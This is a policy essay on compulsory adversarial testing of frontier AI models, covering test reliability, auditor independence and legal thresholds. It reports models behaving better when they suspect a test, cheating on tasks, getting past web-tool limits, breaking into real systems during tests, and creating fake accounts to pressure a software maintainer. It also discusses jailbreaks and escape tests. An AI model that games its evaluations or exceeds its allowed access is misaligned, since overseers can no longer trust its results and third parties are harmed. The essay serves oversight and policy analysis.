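Banks and nuclear plants have a clearer idea than AI developers of what they are defending against. The NRC specifies the attackers that a plant must defeat, including their equipment and tactics. Banks can study real groups such as Scattered Spider, whose members trick helpdesk staff into resetting passwords. AI testers can use some of this knowledge when they test whether a model helps with hacking. They have much less to draw on when they test for help with biological weapons, where real cases are rare, and hardly anything when they test whether a model could escape human control.

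Nuclear regulators also have a clearer idea than AI regulators of what a tolerable result looks like. A plant passes if the attackers don't destroy a target set. There is no comparable threshold for a jailbreak, because its importance depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. This weakens the case for copying nuclear power's pass mark more than it weakens the case for compulsory testing, since the bank tests have no pass mark either. They produce a list of faults that the bank must deal with, and a regulator can require the same of AI developers without first deciding how safe is safe enough.

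Timing is a more practical problem. Aldermoor, the imaginary developer, wants to release its model in six weeks, but the attack phase of a European bank test alone lasts at least twelve. A three-year interval between tests would also be far too long, since a developer may replace its best model several times in that period. Regulators could instead require a short attack on each important new model, and a longer one every year or so on the defences that carry over from one model to the next, such as the company's monitoring and its response to misuse.

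An AI regulator would have one advantage over a bank supervisor, because a model that nobody uses yet can be held back while its developer fixes it. A large bank has to stay open while it repairs its systems, since closing it could do more harm than the weakness. The argument for delaying a release after a bad result is therefore stronger than the finance rules suggest, at least for a new and more capable model.

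Repairs to AI models are less reliable, however. A bank that removes a file of passwords stops attackers from using it, but a developer that blocks a jailbreak may find that a slightly different prompt still works. The developer would therefore need to repeat the attack with variations before anyone accepted the repair. AI models can sometimes also detect a test, as Volkswagen's software did, even if nobody designed them to.

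The comparison with banks fits best for network security. Criminals and foreign governments have reasons to break into a developer's network and steal a model, and they would use familiar methods such as false emails, stolen passwords and attacks through careless suppliers. Testers who work with banks already know how to imitate these attacks. A government could require such a test of every frontier developer now, with few changes to the European rules and without waiting for the science of testing models to improve.

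## Are the tests and the testers good enough to be required?

The people who stage mock attacks to test banks and nuclear plants follow methods that took years to establish. AI testing is much newer, and a law that requires it has to account for the fact that some results prove little.

Testers who find a jailbreak prove that the safeguards can fail, because the developer can repeat the attack and get the same forbidden answer. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, and its strength depends on how good the search was.

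### How much a clean result proves

As in the earlier calculation, let *p* be the chance that a model has a dangerous flaw and *d* the chance that a test finds the flaw if it is there. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the flaw anyway is

*p(1 − d) / (1 − p·d)*

Suppose that 5% of new models have a flaw and the test finds it half the time. Of 1,000 models, 50 have the flaw. The test catches 25 of them and passes the other 25, along with the 950 models that don't have it. So 25 of the 975 models that pass, or about 2.6%, have the flaw. Testing has roughly halved the risk, which is worth doing if the flaw could kill people, but a pass doesn't guarantee that a model is free of the flaw.

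| Chance of a flaw before the test | Chance that the test finds it | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% |

Universal jailbreaks probably belong near the bottom of this table. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If nearly every model has such a flaw, testers who find none probably needed more time.

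A test's result can depend on how long the testers have. According to the same announcement, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. A one-hour test would have failed the older model and passed the newer one, although both could be jailbroken. An official would learn more from the time the testers took than from the pass or fail, because the time indicates how much effort an attacker of similar skill would need.

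The value of *d* also depends on who the testers are and what they try. Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, and that most testing is in English. Most in-house testers know little about linguistics, law or other cultures, so they could easily miss an attack that works only in another language. Real attacks are also often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so a team that concentrates on sophisticated methods may miss the simple ones that criminals would use.

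A developer can respond sensibly to an inconclusive test by adding safeguards. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that several companies did this for new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. A law could require the same response, but the requirement would have to be explicit, because a company in a hurry can just as easily treat "no evidence of danger" as permission to proceed.

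### Models that suspect a test

Bengio and colleagues also conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Test results will overstate a model's safety if it behaves better when it detects a test.

Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider trend, warning that several of the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no awareness of tests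 to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% does not mean that 96% of the results were wrong. Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring an effect by examining models' internal workings for signs that they had treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. It found strong signs in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. A reader cannot tell whether the model became more or less careful in those cases.

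In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat on a task, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence to the start of the prompt that announced a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one scenario, chosen because it had given an informative result in an earlier trial, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other tests.

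By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents react to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its performance, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

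A test of behaviour can make a model look better or worse than it is, and nobody can yet correct for this by adding a fixed margin. A jailbreak that works in a test will usually work for outside users too, but an agent that ignores a warning in an artificial scenario may not do so in real use. An official should therefore ask for evidence from real use before drawing a firm conclusion about the agent.

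### Why this matters more for a pass mark

Suppose a law let a developer release a model only if it cheated in fewer than 10% of runs. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 would have failed without the extra sentence and passed with it. To benefit from this, a developer would only have to leave in place whatever lets the model recognise the official test. It would not have to design a deception the way Volkswagen did.

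If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a small test could easily miss a fault. A hypothetical model might misbehave in 5% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspected nothing in 100 runs, the tester would have a 99% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If it suspected a test in 96 of them, only the other four could reveal the fault, and the chance would fall to about 19%. Real models are probably not this consistent, but the example shows that a regulator can't fix the problem just by requiring somewhat more runs.

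A model's ability to recognize tests weakens a duty to search for faults less. It makes some faults harder to find, but those the testers do find still need fixing, and a clean result does not give the company a right to release the model. Testers can also check a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers, which works the same way whether or not the main model recognizes the test. Developers can compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

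Another, more ordinary difficulty with pass marks is that somebody has to choose the number. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 for biological risk included an exercise in which experts worked with the model on demanding scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports produced with the company's Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's next threshold for biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but describes such assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes" and complains that the company never says what number would have changed it.

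A legislator would also struggle to say whether 15 days is too many, because the number depends on the experts, the problem and the graders. The number is useful as a warning that abilities are growing, but a rule that banned release at 20 days and allowed it at 19 would be arbitrary.

### When the test does the damage

A test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic told each agency and briefed the White House. It considers the impact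 minimal and much less serious than that of the break-ins it disclosed in the summer. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company still cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

The summer's incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it had good reason to treat the real systems it attacked as part of an exercise. Besides producing flattering results, a model's suspicion that it is being tested can therefore lead it to do things it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real.

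Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. The search was careful but missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August while the company was collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, in which a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review. That search found nothing else as serious. A single outside partner had built all four of the faulty tests.

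Government testers have had the same problem. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking and deliberately given it internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says nobody suffered real-world harm but calls the incident serious.

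AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it worked on tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of each test, and a review of how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. If British law had required an AISI hacking test before every release, developers would have had to wait about two months or release their models untested. A law that depends on one tester therefore needs a plan for when that tester can't work.

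Cutting off internet access makes a test safer, but also less like a real attack and possibly easier for the model to recognise. None of this is a strong argument against compulsory testing, because developers and governments were already running these tests without a legal duty. But a mandate would lead to more tests, often run by less experienced firms. A legislature that requires companies to test dangerous abilities should also set rules for containing the tests and decide who pays if a required test damages a third party's system.

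### CAISI and the other testers

America's government testers are productive, but their position is insecure. NIST says CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. The closest British figure comes from AISI, which reports research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years, or about 15 a year. If five frontier developers each released four important models a year, a body of this size would have 20 models to test, more than it is used to, even before retesting any that had been fixed.

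CAISI has had little money for most of its existence. In 2024, Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute that later became CAISI. Its leadership has been less stable than its work. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, complains that the AI researcher Collin Burns left the top job after four days in April, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST then took over temporarily while keeping his own job. A developer might reasonably hesitate to give its most closely guarded model to an office whose head changes so often.

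In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some officials thought the president's new executive order gave another group the work CAISI was already doing. The order also lets the head of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results of its classified hacking tests with developers and researchers.

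Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI keep publishing as much as possible, because open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In July, CAISI still published a joint assessment with AISI, which found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Part of Khanna's complaint in August was specifically that CAISI no longer published what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

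It makes sense to keep a working attack secret, but it is harder to justify withholding the method, the hours spent and the general result, because a new testing firm can't learn from a good test it never sees. If compulsory tests are confidential, they might improve individual models but do little for the science of testing.

Private evaluators are also scarce, as the Frontier Model Forum has acknowledged. One partner built all four of the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, which suggests how much developers can depend on a single supplier. Majumdar and colleagues report that testers can suffer psychologically from dealing with harmful material, which lowers their output and presumably drives some out of the profession.

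### What testing costs

Developers publish the size of their tests more often than the price, but the price can be roughly estimated from the size. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, which would cost a little over $1 million at an assumed rent of $1.50 an hour. Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 had 16 participants in each of two scenarios. If each worked for 16 hours at $200 an hour, their time cost about $100,000, not counting the graders. Four outside experts who attacked a model for 300 hours each at the same rate would cost $240,000.

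These total about $1.4 million, less than 0.3% of annual revenue for the smallest company that California's main duties cover. The wages and prices are guesses, and the total leaves out engineers, secure computers and management, so the true cost could well be several times higher. It would still be small compared with the $30 million in sales that Aldermoor, the imaginary developer, stood to lose by waiting while a rival released its model.

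This affects the argument about incentives. Aldermoor refused a $20 million test that was worth $4.5 million to it. If a test that good cost only $1.4 million, Aldermoor would run it without any law, unless a rival was close behind. Compulsion matters most where testing is slow or a bad result would be expensive. A shortage of money is also probably not the main obstacle to a mandate. A government can raise a testing budget in a year, but training a biologist to attack language models takes much longer.

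### Who chooses and pays the auditor

More testers won't help much if they have a reason to please the company. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has long required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

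The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new auditing system. They assigned auditors to those factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers later repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories went on hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by faulty instruments. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. In response, factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

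This evidence is much stronger than that from the other cases, because chance decided which factories got the new system. It does not show which change mattered most, since the researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. The study also concerns a quantity that an engineer can remeasure in an afternoon. Nobody can measure a language model's danger that directly, so a lenient AI tester would be harder to catch than a lenient auditor in Gujarat, which is a reason to worry more about who pays the tester.

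Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own verifiers, and the companies that signed the September accord are hiring their own auditors. Both arrangements resemble the one that failed in Gujarat, although the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would need a government licence and could lose it. Instead, a levy on developers could fund testing, and the regulator could assign the evaluator.

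Random assignment would be harder for AI. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could measure smoke, but only a handful of firms may be able to test a model for help with biological weapons, so there would be few to draw from. Developers would also object to giving an unfamiliar firm access to an unreleased model. A regulator could partly address both concerns by choosing from a short list of vetted evaluators and not letting any of them test the same developer every time. It could introduce central payment and repeat tests even if the list were very short.

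### Is the science too young?

There is a serious case for waiting, because a legislature that made today's tests compulsory could entrench poor methods and encourage the public to trust unreliable results. In February 2026, NIST (2026) still had only a draft of its best practices for automated benchmarks, which are the easiest kind of test to standardise. According to NIST's list of publications, one paper argues that evaluations would be statistically sounder if evaluators adopted an explicit model for analysing their results, a routine first step in most sciences. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that AISI was still issuing guidance on gaps in evaluation in October.

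Supporters of a mandate reply that neither the testers nor the evidence will appear unless testing is required. Firms train specialists when they expect steady demand. A developer has little reason to pay a second team to repeat the first team's test, or to publish how long a jailbreak took to find, although the science lacks both kinds of data. Finance offers some support for this view, because the EU based much of its detailed rulebook on earlier voluntary tests.

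A mandate will probably create testers, but how good they are depends on whether someone checks their work. New York's law on hiring tools created a market for bias audits, and the experts who studied that market thought it had failed. Gujarat had an audit market too, and before the experiment it mostly produced false readings. A well-designed mandate could pay for checks on the testers' work.

One cheap way to estimate how many flaws testers miss is to have two teams attack the same model without speaking to each other. Suppose one finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it seems to find about 40% of the model's flaws. If its 8 flaws are 40% of the total, the model has about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate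 will be too low if the teams use similar methods, because they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, but even a rough figure for *d* would be much better than none.

A regulator could also plant a fault in a copy of a model and see whether an evaluator finds it. An evaluator that missed most planted faults could lose its place on the list. Neither check would measure how well testers find dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

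Adversarial testing is a young science, which on balance seems a good reason to keep the law modest but not to do without one. Developers already rely on these tests when they decide to release models. If the methods are too weak to justify a legal duty, they are also too weak to justify a company's confidence in its own judgment that a model is safe.

### Duties that today's methods can support

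Current methods are good enough to justify requiring developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons or hacking, even if finding no faults does not prove that a model is safe. Testers know how to attack safeguards in both areas, and they regularly find serious faults. The law could also require developers to record who tested the model, for how long and with what access, and how long each successful attack took to find.

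Adversarial tests can also support legal duties to act on what testers find. Because a working jailbreak proves that a model has a fault, a law can require the developer to fix it, test the fix against variations of the attack, and run the original attack again on later models. The law could also hold back a release until the developer has done this, provided the model contains enough knowledge for the jailbreak to matter. Holding back a model because testers have demonstrated a fault is much easier to defend than certifying one because they found none.

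A minimum standard of resistance is more doubtful but still possible. A regulator could require, for example, that a team with specified skill and access be unable to find a universal jailbreak for biology within 50 hours. Results would vary between teams, so a second team should test any model near the threshold before it passes or fails. The regulator would also have to increase the number of hours as attackers improved, and describe a pass as "no jailbreak in 50 hours" rather than "safe".

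The evidence does not yet support a pass mark for a model's own conduct, such as how often it deceives its users or tries to escape control. A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested distorts these tests the most, in a direction nobody can predict, and there is no agreed way to measure the worst outcomes. A law could still require developers to run such tests, contain them properly and disclose the results, so that officials can learn from them. If the law let a good score decide whether a model may be released, developers would have a strong reason to produce models that score well, and some of those models might only have become better at recognising the test.

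## Which thresholds could trigger a fixed requirement?

A law that requires a biology or hacking test must also specify who has to run it. Requiring a biology test for a spam filter would make little sense, so legislators need a threshold, a measurable line above which the duty applies. They could base it on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue or research spending, a dangerous capability, the number of users or a past incident.

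| Trigger | What it measures | Who can verify it | How a developer could avoid it | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of training, a rough guide to ability | The developer and, in part, its cloud provider | Leave some computing out of the count, or gain ability in other ways | Within a year or two |
| Revenue or research spending | The developer's size | Accountants and tax authorities | Split the company or relabel the spending | Slowly |
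| Dangerous capability | The danger itself, if the test is good | Whoever runs the test | Test badly or not at all | The definition slowly, the test quickly |
| Number of users | How many people a fault could reach | The developer, unless users download the model | Publish the model or sell it through others | Slowly |
| Past incident | A danger that has already appeared | The developer first, officials only if they hear of it | Don't look, or don't report | Hardly at all, but it comes late |

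### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

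The European threshold is more flexible than the American one. A developer that crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that it can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold. According to CSIS, California considered but dropped a weaker power, under which the Attorney General could have asked the legislature to deal with smaller developers.

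*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, calls compute the best available proxy for a model's abilities before release. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure without learning confidential details about the model.

There are two ways to calculate how many operations a training run used. One is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. The other is to count roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and multiply by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Ten thousand chips that each did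 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 52 days. If the company's records showed those chips training the model for 150 days, an inspector would have good reason to ask about the difference.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures. Undeclared training runs are harder to find. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, but it is unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand that information.

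A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or about tenfold every year and a half. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the European threshold within months. By May, the research group Epoch AI was tracking about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and three above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Mythos, which had alarmed the White House a month earlier, was not among the three, probably because outsiders lacked the data to estimate its compute. Officials therefore can't rely on public figures to find the models that a law covers.

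The Commission must update its threshold when technology makes this necessary. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Erben and colleagues also recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the consolidated law of 27 July still set the threshold at 10^25.

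A higher compute threshold would miss more small models, some of which are very capable. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models at coding in 2024 but was almost certainly too small to be covered by SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that September. Such models improve by working longer on each answer, and measures of training compute don't include that work. Better training methods also produce the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time, although the regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it.

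Developers can also dispute which computing counts toward the threshold. A company may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy. Legislators have to decide whether to count that computing, and a company close to the threshold will prefer whichever interpretation keeps it below.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

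They argue that the leading companies change much more slowly than their models do. A developer may retrain a model slightly, combine it with others or give it new tools, and a law that regulates models has to define which of these changes create a new model. Some dangers don't come from a model at all, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a highly capable agent that lacks secret biological information and the other is a weak model that has it.

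Some researchers compare AI developers to banks. Regulators watch the whole bank because a safe financial product can suddenly become risky if the bank behind it fails. Medicines rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them as products.

A company-based law gives a convincing answer to who must test, but it doesn't settle what they must test. Testers have to attack a particular version of a model, and a company that updates its products every week can't give each update 300 hours of testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers disclose their findings and tests at regular intervals and before any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, but someone still has to judge which gains are substantial. The law therefore needs some way to select models as well as companies.

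Research spending seems a better measure than revenue, because it would include a developer that has raised billions and sold almost nothing. Accountants can check either figure. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below a threshold, but courts and bank regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

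A spending threshold can miss a cheap model from a smaller developer. CSIS describes a Michigan bill that tries to deal with this by covering a developer that spent more than $5 million of computing on one model, if it had also spent $100 million on all its models in the previous 12 months. DeepSeek-R1 probably inspired the rule, because it reportedly cost only $6 million but the work that led up to it seems to have cost far more.

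### Users and incidents

The EU already uses reach as a criterion. Under an annex to the AI Act, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union is presumed to have a high impact on the market, and the Commission can consider that impact when it designates a model. Reach is a suitable criterion for faults that do more damage as more people rely on a model. For example, a fault that lets an attacker hijack an agent by hiding instructions on a web page matters far more with 500 million users than with 500, even if the model has no unusual abilities.

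The number of users is a poor trigger for a biology test, because one user with a pathogen is enough to cause harm. That number is also unknown until after release, so it can trigger a test of the next model but not of the first.

A past incident is the strongest evidence of danger, and some regulators already treat one as grounds for testing. British financial authorities, for example, may ask a bank to undergo a simulated attack after a security failure. This trigger is harder to use for AI because the developer usually learns of an incident first. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Developers would also have a reason to search their records less carefully if an incident led to an expensive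 test.

An incident therefore works better as an extra trigger than as the main one. After a model breaks out of its test environment, an official could order a new containment test for that model and any others that share its training, whatever their size.

### The circular problem

A capability threshold is appealing because legislators are most concerned about what a model can do, but somebody has to test the model to learn whether it has crossed that threshold.

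Suppose a law required a full biology test for every model that could help a novice make a pathogen. Aldermoor, the imaginary developer that relied on a standard benchmark, doesn't know whether its model can do this, and could find out only by running something close to the full test. If it never looks, neither the company nor the regulator learns that the test is required. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a rule would give developers a perverse incentive not to investigate or disclose dangerous properties, at a time when the public depends on developers for most of what it knows.

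California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem by requiring large developers to report how they assess the risk, but each developer still chooses its own threshold and test. A company with an insensitive test can get results below its threshold for years.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

Legislators can require testing in two stages, so that no one has to know how dangerous a model is before the first test. Developers that exceed a crude threshold, such as one for compute or research spending, must run a cheap screening test. If the result is worrying, they must then run the full test, with outside experts and long attacks on the safeguards.

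Suppose 100 models cross the crude threshold in a year and 5 of them are dangerous. The screen costs $0.2 million per model and flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. The full test costs $5 million per model and, for simplicity, is assumed to be always correct.

| | Models | Go on to the full test | Pass the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe | 95 | 9.5 | 85.5 |
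| Total | 100 | 14 | 86 |

The screens cost $20 million and the 14 full tests cost $70 million, for a total of $90 million. Full tests for all 100 models would cost $500 million. On average, the scheme misses one dangerous model every two years.

That saving is small compared with the possible harm. Testing every model would cost another $410 million and catch, on average, the half a dangerous model that the screen misses. If a dangerous model did $10 billion of damage, as in the earlier example of Aldermoor's incentives, the extra testing would prevent an average of $5 billion of damage. On money alone, it would be better to test everything. The stronger argument for a screen is that there are not enough skilled testers for 100 full tests a year, and 86 of the models would not have to wait for one.

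A regulator worried about missing dangerous models could make the screen more sensitive. If the screen caught 98% of dangerous models but wrongly flagged 30% of safe ones, about 33 models would go on to the full test. The total cost would rise to $187 million, and the scheme would miss only 0.1 dangerous models a year.

A real full test also misses some dangerous models. If it detected only half of the dangerous models it was run on, testing all 100 models would miss 2.5 dangerous ones on average, and the two-stage scheme would miss 2.75. A regulator would then gain more by improving the full test than by extending it to every model.

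The screen would do worse than these figures suggest if developers trained their models to pass it, or if a model performed below its ability when it detected signs of a test. An official could give the full test to a few randomly chosen models that had passed the screen. Five such tests a year would cost $25 million and have only about a 3% chance of finding a dangerous model if the screen worked as intended. That chance would be higher if developers were cheating, because more of the models that passed would be dangerous.

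The cost of screening also affects where the crude compute threshold should be set. At $0.2 million each, screening all 18 or so models that Epoch AI tracked above 10^25 operations would cost $3.6 million, so it would hardly matter if some were harmless. Fully testing all of them would cost $90 million. The EU's low threshold would suit a screen well. It is harder to defend as the trigger for all the duties in Article 55, although the developer's right to argue that its model is less capable works somewhat like a screen.

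### Four capabilities to screen for

The three state laws already name some of the capabilities most often proposed as triggers: help with weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control. They don't list automated AI research separately, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for it in their frameworks. Developers revise these frameworks often, so any threshold cited from them should be dated.

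For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's April 2025 framework rated a model "high" if it could give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wanted to create a known threat. The next level, "critical", included helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a similar first threshold, at significant help for people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree. As a precaution, both companies have treated models as past their first threshold, but Anthropic judged in 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next threshold.

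The developers' first thresholds are similar enough for a common test. The screening test could be a secret set of questions, written by specialists, about why a laboratory procedure has failed. For the full test, outside biologists could spend a fixed number of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. Evaluators could also have novices attempt a harmless version of the task, half with the model and half without. That trial measures most directly how much the model helps, but it is slow, so it would suit major new models better than small updates.

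For hacking, the same OpenAI document set the "high" threshold at the ability to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or to automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Frontier models such as Mythos have clearly reached that level. Officials need a harder threshold, because one that every leading model has crossed no longer helps them choose between models. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks could provide one, since GPT-5.5 failed to complete the network that imitated an industrial control system.

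Hacking is probably the easiest of the four to set a compulsory test for, because a computer can record whether the attack reached its target. The regulator would have to keep the test networks isolated from the internet and replace them regularly, since developers would learn the old ones.

The thresholds for automated AI research are much harder to turn into a test. OpenAI set its "high" threshold at the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of "critical" was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No one could confirm this until the acceleration had already lasted for months.

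In 2026, GPT‑Red already did part of the work of OpenAI's human testers, but finding attacks is one task with a clear measure of success, and it doesn't show how much faster the company's research as a whole is moving. In November, the EU's AI Office gave the AI Act's advisory forum a review of technical developments that covered this subject, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. For now, a law could more easily set fixed requirements for a report than for a test. Every large developer could state, in the same form, which research tasks its models complete without human help, how much computing they control and how quickly each new generation arrives.

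A test of whether a model can evade human control has to separate ability from inclination. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework based its first level on ability, specifically whether a model understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, to get around basic oversight. In April 2025, OpenAI had no firm threshold in this area and treated models hiding their abilities, copying themselves and undermining safeguards as subjects for research. Models have since broken out of several test environments.

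A law could require a standard test of ability, in which evaluators put each model in the same sealed environment, tell it to escape or to switch off a monitor, and record how far it gets. This would not show whether the model would try without being told to, and a model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts results on that question most. A high score for ability could therefore lead to stricter containment, but good behavior in testing should not be grounds for an exemption.

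### The classified line

The American government has its own secret capability threshold. Under the June 2026 executive order, officials measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other agencies, then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Only covered models fall under the voluntary review before release.

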